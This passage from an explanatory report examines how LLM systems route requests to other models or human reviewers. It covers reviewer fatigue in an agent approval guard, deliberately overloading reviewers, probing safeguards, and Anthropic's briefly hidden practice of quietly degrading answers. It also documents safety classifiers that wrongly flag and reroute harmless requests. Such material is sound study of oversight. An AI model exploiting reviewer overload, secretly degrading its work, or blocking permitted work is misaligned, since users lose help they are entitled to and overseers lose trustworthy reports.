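Results on the conflict tasks improved every time. But the router escalated none of the other 53 tasks, so the stricter procedure can't have caused ChatGPT 5.5 to lose 12 of them. If chance can produce a drop of 12, it can also produce gains of 4 to 8. In the first set-up, the router escalated only 29 of 244 attempts at the conflict tasks. Eight of these tasks went from failing to passing, and at least a third of the successful attempts at those eight must have been made without the stricter procedure.

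The timing result doesn't depend on those gains. It suggests that a system should check for conflict again whenever a new instruction, document or database result arrives. Checking only after each user message can be too late. If the fiscal-year assistant retrieves a database note showing that a subsidiary uses a different calendar, it may answer before the employee writes again. The last useful time to check is just before the assistant queries the database for revenue, when it chooses the months. Chen, Liu and Yu similarly require a recheck before each change to the records.

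Late switching has its own risk because the second model normally receives the conversation so far, including any wrong answers from the first. Those answers could make it more likely to repeat the mistake, as earlier turns did in Camassa and Shiller's experiments. It is probably safer to give the second model the instructions, documents and question without the first model's answers. The same applies to cascades, some of which ask the second model to revise the first answer instead of starting again.

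### Keeping the model and changing how it decodes

A system can also keep the request with the same model and change how that model chooses its words. Adaptive Regime Routing, the full name of the word-by-word method that Jiang and colleagues built on comparing confidence, does this. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next token y twice, without the context and with it, and combines the two:

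q(y) ∝ p_without(y)^(1 − τ) × p_with(y)^τ

At τ = 1 this is ordinary decoding. Values below 1 move the answer towards the prior, and values above 1 move it further towards the context. The method sets τ to 1 + d if the model's top probability is higher with the context than without it, and to 1 − d otherwise, where d is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1.

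Jiang and colleagues tested each model on 400 questions where its prior was wrong and the context was right, like the fiscal-year case, and on 400 where the prior was right and the context was wrong. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers with ordinary decoding and then with their method.

| Model | Context right, prior wrong | Context wrong, prior right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.5 → 75.0 | 4.5 → 33.3 |
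| Mistral-7B | 91.3 → 88.0 | 5.3 → 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 → 85.8 | 1.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama2-13B | 86.5 → 84.3 | 1.8 → 17.0 |
| Llama3-8B, instruction-trained | 92.5 → 86.8 | 0.8 → 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-trained | 81.0 → 76.5 | 2.5 → 26.5 |
| Llama2-13B, instruction-trained | 77.0 → 59.2 | 0.5 → 11.0 |

The method makes every model better at resisting a wrong document, though they still fail on at least two-thirds of those questions. Where the context is right, only one model improves. All three instruction-trained models in the table, the kind that an assistant would use, get worse. (A fourth, from the Qwen family, wrote full sentences that the exact-match test couldn't score.)

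For the instruction-trained Llama3-8B, the trade is worthwhile if the context is wrong in more than about 20% of its conflicts with the prior. For Llama2-13B, the threshold is about 63%. Retrieved web pages might be wrong in more than 20% of conflicts, but a company's statements about its own calendar would almost never be wrong that often, so ordinary decoding is better for the fiscal-year assistant.

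Always pushing the model towards the context can also lower its score. Context-aware decoding, an older method that does this with a fixed τ of 2 in these tests, reduced Llama3-8B's score from 59.5% to 21.8% on the questions where the context was right. Some of the errors were in the length of the answer, not the choice of source. Llama3-8B tended to keep copying from the passage after giving the right name, while Qwen2.5-7B stopped early and shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland".

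All of these methods need the model's token probabilities and about twice the computation per token. Like the detectors that rely on the same comparison, they can't help when the context doesn't change the model's probabilities.

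## Handing the request to a person: capacity, fatigue and cost

If no model handles a request reliably, the system can ask the employee who made it or send the case to a reviewer. The employee knows what they meant and can often say so in a few seconds, while a reviewer may have to guess. A reviewer is more useful when the employee can't judge the answer or when a mistake would affect other people.

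### Asking the requester

Under OpenAI's published rule for its models, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. It should usually attempt the task and say what would help it do better, unless a mistake would be too harmful or the request is too unclear. OpenAI also suggests replacing trivial questions with a stated assumption that the user can correct. This suits the fiscal-year assistant. If it writes "Q1 (January to March) revenue was...", an employee who knows the company's calendar can see that the assistant has followed its prior instead of the instruction, and stating the assumption adds only a few words.

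*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how often agents can interrupt the user and rates each question they ask. A question rates highly if the agent's next action depends on the answer and only the user can supply it. The rating compares asking with the best alternative, such as using a sensible default or looking the answer up. By this test, the assistant shouldn't ask what Q1 means when its system prompt defines it, but it should ask about a subsidiary's "Q1 results" if it can't look up the subsidiary's calendar. "Do these figures cover April to June or January to March?" is a good way to ask, because it covers one point in words the employee understands.

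Models are poor at deciding when to ask for clarification. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), larger models often answered directly whatever the prompt, while the small OLMo2-7B often asked for clarification. Some questions were about ambiguities the models had invented to explain why their own answers varied. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent configurations on vague instructions for running software systems. Agents changed the wrong thing mainly when the target was ambiguous, and signs that a mistake could do wide damage had little effect on their behavior. A model that is confident Q1 means January to March has no reason to ask, so the conflict detector has to trigger the question.

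*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people also seldom asked about ambiguous wording. When they did ask something, they had usually already acted and wanted to check the result. Reasoning models asked more often.

Asking for clarification too often wastes users' time, as *CLARA* (2026) shows for questions about cancer genomics data. CLARA decides whether to ask by checking whether different readings of a question change the result. On a test with difficult wording, it missed no ambiguity that mattered but interrupted 13 queries needlessly. A machine-learning classifier was more accurate overall and interrupted less, but it missed one ambiguity that mattered. CLARA is the better choice if one miss is worse than 13 needless interruptions. At 20 seconds each, those interruptions take about four minutes, which seems acceptable to avoid silently changing a result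 about cancer patients. In a busier system, though, users might learn to ignore the questions.

### The bill for 100,000 requests

In the earlier base-rate example, a detector raised 11,400 flags on 100,000 requests, and 1,600 of the flags were real conflicts. At two minutes per flag, checking them all takes 380 hours, or about 14 minutes per real conflict. If a reviewer costs $45 an hour (an invented figure), the checks cost $17,100, or $1.50 per flag. Over 20 working days, the flags average 570 a day. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on them can check 180, so the company needs four reviewers.

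Many real conflicts need no correction, because the assistant follows the instruction anyway. Suppose it follows its prior instead in a quarter of the 1,600, and reviewers fix 80% of those errors. The company then pays $17,100 to fix 320 errors, or about $53 each. If reviewers also wrongly change 1% of the other 11,000 answers, they add 110 errors, and the cost per net error removed rises to $81.

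Moving the threshold greatly changes the cost. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve for requests with a conflict and another of the same width for requests without one.

| Share of other requests flagged | Conflicts caught, of 2,000 | Flags | Hours | Bill | Cost per extra conflict caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 840 | 1,820 | 61 | $2,730 | $3 |
| 5% | 1,360 | 6,260 | 209 | $9,390 | $13 |
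| 10% | 1,600 | 11,400 | 380 | $17,100 | $32 |
| 20% | 1,800 | 21,400 | 713 | $32,100 | $75 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. At the 10% setting, the average conflict costs about $11 to catch, but the last 240 cost $32 each. Only one caught conflict in five leads to a corrected error (a quarter of 80%), so each extra correction costs five times as much, or about $16, $64, $161 and $375 for the four rows. If an error costs $50, as in the earlier deferral example, only the strictest threshold is worthwhile. If it costs $500, all four are, before counting any answers the reviewers spoil.

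Asking the employees the same 11,400 questions would take about 63 hours of their time at 20 seconds each, and they are more likely to know the answers. But 86% of the questions would be pointless, so the company would still want a strict threshold.

### Why a fixed price per review fails

The $1.50 covers the reviewer's time but not the delay before a review starts. In a simple queue model with one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average review length, where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews average two minutes, the average wait is 2 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 8 minutes at 80% and 38 minutes at 95%.

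An extra flag also delays the requests behind it. It adds about 6 minutes to the total waiting time across all flagged requests when the reviewer is busy half the time, 48 minutes at 80% and 13 hours at 95%. A price per flag that is right when the reviewer has little work can therefore be far too low when the workload rises.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, derive what should replace the fixed price when each person or model can take only a set share of the work. The best rule sends each task to whichever has the highest value of

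μₐ(x) − λₐ

where μₐ(x) is the chance that person or model *a* gets task x right, and λₐ is a *shadow price* for using up its capacity. The shadow price depends on what else needs reviewing and may have little to do with wages. If reviewers can take 2% of requests, the rule sends them the 2% on which their accuracy exceeds the assistant's by the most.

Nobody knows the shadow price in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate it with a running counter. With a 2% share, each review raises the reviewer's counter by 0.98 and each request that goes elsewhere lowers it by 0.02, but never below zero. The system subtracts a multiple of the counter from the reviewer's estimated accuracy, so each review makes the next less likely. This effect takes 49 requests to wear off. However, the method learns from the correct answer to every task, which the fiscal-year assistant wouldn't have for requests it kept.

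### Deferring to a queue

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* models the queue directly. The system pays for each wrong answer it lets through, for each review and for every step that a case spends waiting. It should defer when the model's chance of being right is below

τ(b) = 1 − M(b)/cₑ

where b is the number of cases waiting, cₑ is the cost of a wrong answer, and M(b) is the price of a review plus the future cost of making the queue longer. In the main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review 0.25 and each step of waiting 0.03, and the experts have a 35% chance of finishing a case at each step.

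If reviews were instant, the threshold would be 0.75. At the last step of a run, when no later requests will compete for the experts, the formulas give a threshold of 0.69 with an empty queue, 0.35 with four cases waiting and 0.09 with seven. So at that step, an answer with a 50% chance of being right should go to an expert if the queue is empty, but straight to the user if four cases are waiting.

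A separate simulation with higher penalties for errors and waiting shows how much the experts' speed matters. The model alone was right 67.8% of the time.

| Chance of finishing a case at each step | Average threshold | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 77.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 88.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 99.4% |

The model and its confidence signal are the same in every row. The final accuracy is flattering, because the simulated experts never make mistakes.

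The system learns the model's accuracy only from completed reviews. If it uses a plain average of past results, a few lucky answers at one confidence level can make it stop sending those cases for review, so it never corrects its estimate. The proposed algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate until it has enough reviews.

On medical exam questions answered by Qwen3-4B, KL-PBD's loss exceeded the best possible policy's by the equivalent of about 100 wrong answers in 100,000 requests. With plain averages instead of cautious estimates, the excess was about 2,240. It was about 7,610 for a comparable method that ignored the queue unless it was full, so knowing the queue's length mattered more than caution.

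Confidence here means agreement among 20 sampled answers. On the medical questions, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time when all 20 agreed, and KL-PBD can learn that accuracy from reviews. But the average for a confidence level can still hide rare conflicts. The method works with any score that sorts requests into levels, so an operator could use a conflict score instead of confidence.

### Reviewers who tire

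A long queue delays the answer, and a long shift can also make it worse. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model this with a curve in which a person warms up briefly and then declines. After the peak, accuracy is

w(n) = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

where n is the number of cases the person has handled in the session, m is the midpoint of the decline and k is its steepness. On one of their example curves, for a session of 100 cases, accuracy is 92% after 20 cases, 73% after 50 and 53% after 80.

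FALCON takes as input each image and the number of cases the expert has already handled. It learns by trial and error whether to give the image to the expert, while keeping the expert's share of the work within set limits. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 categories, FALCON beat the best of four methods that ignore fatigue by 0.8 points when the simulated expert stayed sharp, 3.8 points with normal fatigue and 5.0 points with rapid fatigue. These figures compare accuracy averaged over different divisions of the work. The advantage grows with fatigue, as it should if FALCON uses the workload information.

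Every test used simulated experts. In one, they tired according to a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of radiologists, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings, and FALCON again did best. But the simulated experts' mistakes are random, every case tires them equally, and they recover only between sessions. A real reviewer's mistakes would probably cluster on particular cases, such as questions about an unfamiliar calendar. In the finance example, four reviewers would each get more than 140 flags a day, which exceeds the 100 readings the radiologists' curve covers, though reading mammograms is different work.

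Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the same idea to a guard that decides which of a coding agent's actions need human approval. The test set has 125 actions, most of them hard to judge, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. A language model scores each action for risk, and the guard sends any action above a threshold to a person. Turan sets a penalty of 50 for each forbidden action that gets through and 1 for each needless question. If the reviewer never tires, asking about almost every action gives the lowest total penalty.

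Turan then simulates a reviewer who is perfect for the first C cases, after which reliability falls by two percentage points per case until it reaches 20%. With C = 25, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is 50% at the 50th case and 20% from the 65th onward.

| Cases before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | When the guard escalates everything |
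|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about fewer actions is safer in every row, but this follows from the assumed decline, as Turan acknowledges. The reviewer also gets no breaks. An operator therefore shouldn't copy the 64% or the 72%. Choosing the best threshold reduces the share of dangerous actions that get through by 13 to 17 points, while raising capacity from 10 cases to 50 reduces it by more than 30. Spending money on shorter shifts or a second reviewer may therefore do more good than spending it on a better threshold.

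Someone could also overload reviewers on purpose so that a harmful request gets less attention. Escalating fewer routine cases leaves reviewers more capacity to handle the extra requests, but Turan's simulations show that this protection has a limit.

### Savings in two applied systems

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small linear model to estimate the probability that an LLM's content moderation decision is right. The estimate is based on the LLM's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it called the evidence or the policy inconclusive. Cases below a threshold go to a person. With GPT-4o-mini on text, they report that, compared with using the best single signal, this reduced the cost from $132 to $38 and the number of reviews from 331 to 148.

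Those dollar figures exaggerate the saving. The formula adds a cost for each missed error and also subtracts a credit for each caught one, so it counts caught errors twice. The published accuracy figures imply that the learned system caught about 105 of 150 errors, and the best single signal about 117. Bachar and colleagues price a review at 0.64 times the cost of an error. If each error counts once, the learned system costs the equivalent of 140 errors, the single signal 245, and no review 150. The learned system is therefore 43% cheaper than the single signal but only 7% cheaper than no review.

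At that price, a review pays only if more than 64% of the escalated decisions are wrong. In this test 71% were, but about a sixth of all decisions in the test set were wrong. If only 5% were wrong and the detector worked equally well, about 39% of the escalated decisions would be wrong, and the company would do better without review.

The distinction between two kinds of "inconclusive" may be the most useful part of the design. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using gaps in the policy to improve the guidelines. Similarly, if the finance assistant's reviewers keep seeing the same undefined term, defining it once in the system prompt takes less work than reviewing it every time.

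Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, put a person at the end of a cascade. They give more detail in a workshop version, *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*:

1. A small model answers.
2. The same model or a larger one estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the system calibrates this estimate on 100 labelled examples.
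3. If the probability is too low, the larger model writes a new answer.
4. If the estimate itself is too uncertain at either stage, the question goes to a person.

The Llama cascade, in which the larger model checks answers, gained more than twice as much accuracy per unit of extra computation as using the larger model throughout on the easier of two sets of grade-school science questions, and 38% more on the harder set. It had no clear advantage on two sets of medical questions. When the system also adjusted its thresholds using answers from people, its combined cost of errors, computation and human help was lower than either model's alone on three of the four datasets. The published version adds a fifth dataset and reports better results than single models in most cases.

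In these tests, each question sent to a person counts as 0.1 of an error, however many others are waiting. The system is also likely to miss the fiscal-year error, because a checking model that shares the prior will approve the answer before any person sees it. In *CascadeDebate*, Chang, Kwon and colleagues have several models discuss uncertain cases first to reduce needless escalation. That could save reviewers' time, but a shared prior would mislead the whole group.

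### Whether reviewers correct the error

A reviewer may still approve a wrong answer to a correctly routed request. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) suggests that people skip independent checks most when they are under mental load, and that fluent explanations make a language model's output seem more credible.

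Reviewers can easily miss the fiscal-year error because the arithmetic is correct. Those who have seen mostly false alarms may not look much further.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of what reduces over-reliance on AI, reports that explanations can make it worse, but that they help when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For the finance assistant, the review screen could show "months used: January to March" beside "company Q1: April to June", so the reviewer only has to compare two short lines. A paragraph justifying the assistant's answer would probably do more harm than good.

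Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. Reviewers could enter which months they think the employee means before the screen shows the AI's answer. If this adds 30 seconds to each two-minute review, the 11,400 flags take 475 hours instead of 380. The cost per corrected error then falls only if reviewers correct over 25% more errors, for example more than 75% of them instead of 60%.

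An operator can measure this by mixing known errors into the reviewers' work, as with the calendar questions that test whether a reviewer shares the prior. Spreading the errors across the shift would also show how quickly reviewers tire, which neither Turan nor Zhang and colleagues measured.

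## What deployed routers detect and how users have fared

Several companies run routers in public products, but none lists conflict between an instruction and a model's prior as a trigger. Their routers detect signs of distress, topics that could help someone cause serious harm, or requests simple enough for a cheaper model. An employee's question about Q1 revenue shows no distress or danger and looks simple, so these routers would either leave it with the original model or send it to a weaker one.

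These products therefore provide no evidence on how well a system can detect conflict. They do show what happens when a system moves people's requests to a model they didn't choose, which a conflict router would also do.

### Distress in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's router uses the context of a conversation to choose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would also send a conversation to a reasoning model, such as GPT-5-thinking, when it detected signs of acute distress, even if the user had selected a different model. OpenAI explained that reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests and had been harder to manipulate.

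This router comes closer than the others to routing by expected conflict, because OpenAI chose the model it switches to partly for how reliably that model follows instructions. But the user's state of mind triggers the switch. OpenAI didn't claim to estimate whether the first model was about to break a guideline, and that model might have given a distressed person a good answer.

By late September, users were objecting strongly to what was happening to their conversations with GPT-4o. On 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a safety router that worked message by message, and that any switch was temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

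Disclosing a model switch on request helps only people who already suspect one. Someone who receives a plausible revenue total has no reason to ask which model produced it.

By October, OpenAI had changed the destination to GPT-5 Instant for sensitive conversations that start on GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model, so that help arrives faster, according to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). OpenAI has released newer models since, and the destination may have changed again. After a change like this, the operator of a conflict router would have to remeasure the second model's accuracy on flagged requests.

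According to the same document, OpenAI was building a system to predict whether a user is under 18, and would give the more protected version of ChatGPT to anyone the system couldn't confidently classify. OpenAI thus chose in advance to have errors in these uncertain cases fall on adults, who could correct them by verifying their age.

### Substitution in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has also rerouted requests for cybersecurity reasons. In February 2026, OpenAI warned that its automated monitors on GPT-5.3-Codex might affect developers and security professionals while it was still calibrating them. On 12 February, a paying user wrote in a Hacker News thread, *Ask HN* (2026), that Codex had become slower in the afternoon and felt very different. The user turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex.

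*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that, as of late April, when a classifier detected suspicious activity, the whole request went to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyberattacks. Codex showed a notice, and the model's name appeared in the response log. If an account was flagged repeatedly, all of its requests could go to GPT-5.2 until the user passed an identity check or OpenAI lifted the restriction. Vaughan also counts dozens of reports from developers whose legitimate work was flagged.

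Rerouting a whole account may make sense when the concern is a malicious user, but it would be a poor way to handle expected conflict. Employees who often ask about suppliers' calendar quarters would trigger many false positives, and even their requests to translate invoices could then go to the second model.

OpenAI later gave users more choice about delays. For some GPT-5.6 models in Codex and the API (the interface developers use to call models), OpenAI may tell users that a request needs extra safety checks, which can take time. They can wait or retry with a faster model that may be less capable. The finance assistant could offer a similar choice when reviewers are busy.

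For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI also recommends that developers pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval and block them if nobody can review them. By contrast, the queueing policy in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* sends more answers straight to the user as the queue grows. Blocking is safer for an action that nobody can undo, but for a revenue figure it is probably better to give the answer and state which months it covers.

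### Flagged topics on Claude

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that check for possible misuse. If one flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was told. The classifiers also looked for *distillation*, which means using a model's outputs to train a competing model. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus, its next most capable model, was far better than a refusal.

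Anthropic's fallback model is weaker by design, to keep Fable's most dangerous abilities away from attackers. A conflict router, by contrast, needs a model that is more likely to follow the instruction. The fallback's success at preventing misuse is therefore not evidence of whether switching models would fix the fiscal-year error.

Anthropic has since extended and varied the scheme. The table shows where flagged requests go, based on Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

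| Flagged topic | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Some work on building frontier language models | An Opus model | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Distillation, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning | An Opus model | Blocked | Blocked |

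The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious. A conflict router would need the same coverage, since it has to read the system prompt as well as the question.

Anthropic's apps show a notice at each switch and a label with the name of the model that answered. The conversation then stays on the second model until the user changes it back, but the flagged text is still in the conversation and may trigger another switch. Users can turn off automatic switching, but the classifiers keep running. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or send it to another model.

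With a conflict router, this pause would be a good time to ask which months the employee means. But at realistic base rates of conflict, most flags would be false, so the pauses would annoy people.

### What developers can see

Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the API returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". A developer can name up to three models to try next. The final response identifies the model that answered, and a usage record lists every attempt.

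This usage record matters because other signs of a switch can be missing. After a conversation falls back once, the API can send later requests straight to the second model for about an hour. Those responses contain no marker of a switch because no model declined that turn. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that analytics will be wrong if developers record the model they requested instead of the one that answered.

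The effect on a test can be large. Suppose an operator sends 1,000 questions about the fiscal calendar to a model that gets 98% of them right, but a router passes 200 of them to a substitute that gets 60% of those right. The operator would measure an accuracy of 90.4% and conclude that the first model fails almost five times as often as it does. Any detector trained on those results would learn a mixture of two models' failures. A substitute that did better than the first model would instead hide failures that the detector needs to learn from.

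Bricken and colleagues also list ways a fallback can fail to apply. Each API call needs its own fallback setting, which developers can easily forget in the code behind a retry button or in an agent started by another agent. When several agents work together, only the one that received the refusal moves to the other model. If the finance assistant used one agent to choose the months and another to write the summary, switching only the writer to the other model would leave the error in place.

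Like human reviewers, the fallback model has limited capacity. If it is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, the user gets the refusal. Operators therefore have to reserve enough capacity on it for the expected number of flagged requests.

### Which safeguards were hidden

Accounts of the Fable 5 launch differ on whether Anthropic told users about all of its restrictions. In *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5*, Osmani groups machine learning and distillation together and complains that users can be "routed more conservatively without being told". Anthropic separates the two in its statements. In its launch announcement, it promised to tell users whenever a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation fell back to Opus.

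The hidden safeguard applied only to work on frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable would still answer these requests rather than having them routed to another model, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or the model's activations. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

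The reaction was fierce despite that small share. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics worried that the secrecy would hinder academic research. A researcher who gets a poor result can't tell whether the idea was bad or Anthropic had made the model less helpful.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology do, and that developers would receive a reason. Anthropic apologised and called its original choice the wrong trade-off.

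Anthropic had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to find its limits. A hidden safeguard can therefore be less robust, which lets it target fewer requests and ship sooner with few false positives. Anthropic told Fortune that users might see more false positives after the change to a visible safeguard.

This argument for secrecy hardly applies to conflict routing. Employees asking about Q1 have no reason to disguise the question from a system that would help them get the right months. An operator can therefore tell them about a switch and what triggered it without making the detector easier to evade.

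### Who gets the false positives

At launch, Anthropic put the share of Fable 5 sessions with a fallback at under 5% on average and acknowledged that some flagged requests would be harmless. The figure includes both correct and incorrect flags and counts sessions, which may contain many requests, so it isn't a false positive rate.

The average also doesn't show which users are affected. Suppose biologists account for 3% of sessions, and the classifiers flag 80% of theirs but only 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is then 3.4%, still below 5%, but biologists receive about 70% of the flags. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic does advise against using Fable for professional biology research because so many requests fall back.

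Osmani's examples show how broad the filter was. He reports that Opus took over when he asked "What is a cell?", requested help with nicotine withdrawal, or used a variable called "DNA" in code. A calculator for clinical trial statistics and a question asking the model to name its favorite lobe-finned fish also triggered the switch. He suggests that any text containing "bio" triggered the filter, but this explanation is less reliable than his list, because his example, "dependency", doesn't contain "bio".

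Anthropic had announced that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back, so some of these weren't classifier mistakes in the narrow sense. It had chosen a broad topic because it couldn't yet reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. A detector that flagged every mention of "Q1" would likewise catch many real conflicts, but its false positives would fall on employees who deal with suppliers, because they often mean the calendar quarter.

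On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that interventions on medical and biology questions would fall by 85%, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that sells routing told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but it is plausible that people leave when a product often gives them a weaker model than the one they chose.

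A fall in interventions alone doesn't show that a detector has improved. Anthropic could have reduced interventions with a more accurate classifier, a narrower definition of risk or a higher threshold, and a higher threshold lets through more requests that are dangerous. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what share of truly risky requests the classifiers caught before and after. Operators of conflict routers should likewise report both misses and false alarms.

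Users can also pay for requests that are blocked by mistake. In June, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before the model produced any output. By September it was charging for such blocks in biology, distillation and frontier model development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic says that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories.

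Both companies offer verification to people whose legitimate work keeps triggering the classifiers. OpenAI lets users verify their identity, and Anthropic has programs for cybersecurity and life sciences organisations. This reduces the burden on specialists, but they have to apply. The problem is easier to fix for the finance assistant, because the company using it already knows who works with suppliers and could have it read "quarter" as the calendar quarter by default for that team.

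### Routers built to save money

Cloudflare's AI Gateway lets companies send requests to models from many providers. *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) introduced a router on 30 September that weighs the expected quality of an answer against its price. A classifier scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026).

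Two of these scores could pick up some conflicts. The question about Q1 revenue depends on context, because "our" and "Q1" refer to a particular company. But a question about the time of tomorrow's meeting also depends on context, and it involves no conflict. Ambiguity is also a poor guide here, because the system prompt defines Q1 exactly. Neither score measures whether a given model will ignore that definition.

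On Cloudflare's own benchmark, Auto Router's success rate was ten percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. If an Opus request costs 10 cents, the router saves about $6.67 over 100 requests but causes ten more failures, so it saves money overall only if each failure costs less than about 67 cents. The router may be a good deal for a drafting tool whose users just try again. In the earlier example, where an error costs the finance department $50, ten more failures would cost $500.

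InfoQ also reports that some practitioners doubt the stakes score would stay reliable over a long agent session. Each step can look trivial even when the session as a whole has high stakes. For instance, the finance assistant's database query may contain only two dates and an account name, but a wrong date would make the final report wrong.

Other routers sold to businesses have a similar purpose. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, from November 2026, encourages customers to evaluate cost and quality on their own workloads and lets them steer requests when necessary. TrueFoundry sorts requests into simple, medium and complex. On graded academic questions, it reports 98% of the quality of using Opus 5 for everything, at 69% lower cost. It acknowledges that its free classifier sorts prompts by their shape, not their true difficulty. This is a serious weakness for detecting conflict,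 since a model's default answer to a short, plain question can be wrong.

LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* gives more direct evidence against relying on complexity. LiteLLM compared two of its own routers on three Gemini models. Both saved about 58%, but the router that sorted requests by meaning got 82 of 90 exact-answer questions right, while the one that used a rule-based complexity score got 71. The complexity score didn't predict when the cheapest model's answer would be good enough, and the router that used it didn't do significantly better than a shuffled control, which spends the same amount but assigns requests to models at random. Price was also a poor guide to quality, since the middle model cost 14.1 times as much as the cheapest and gave worse results.

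A shuffled control would be just as useful for testing a conflict router. The operator could take logged questions about quarters, send a random sample to the second model, equal in number to those the detector sent, and check whether the detector's choices lead to fewer answers with the wrong months. This requires sufficiently detailed logs. Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) describes a setting that protects confidential data by recording the model, cost and duration of each request without storing its text. An operator who uses it can see which model answered, but would have to record the months used in each answer separately.
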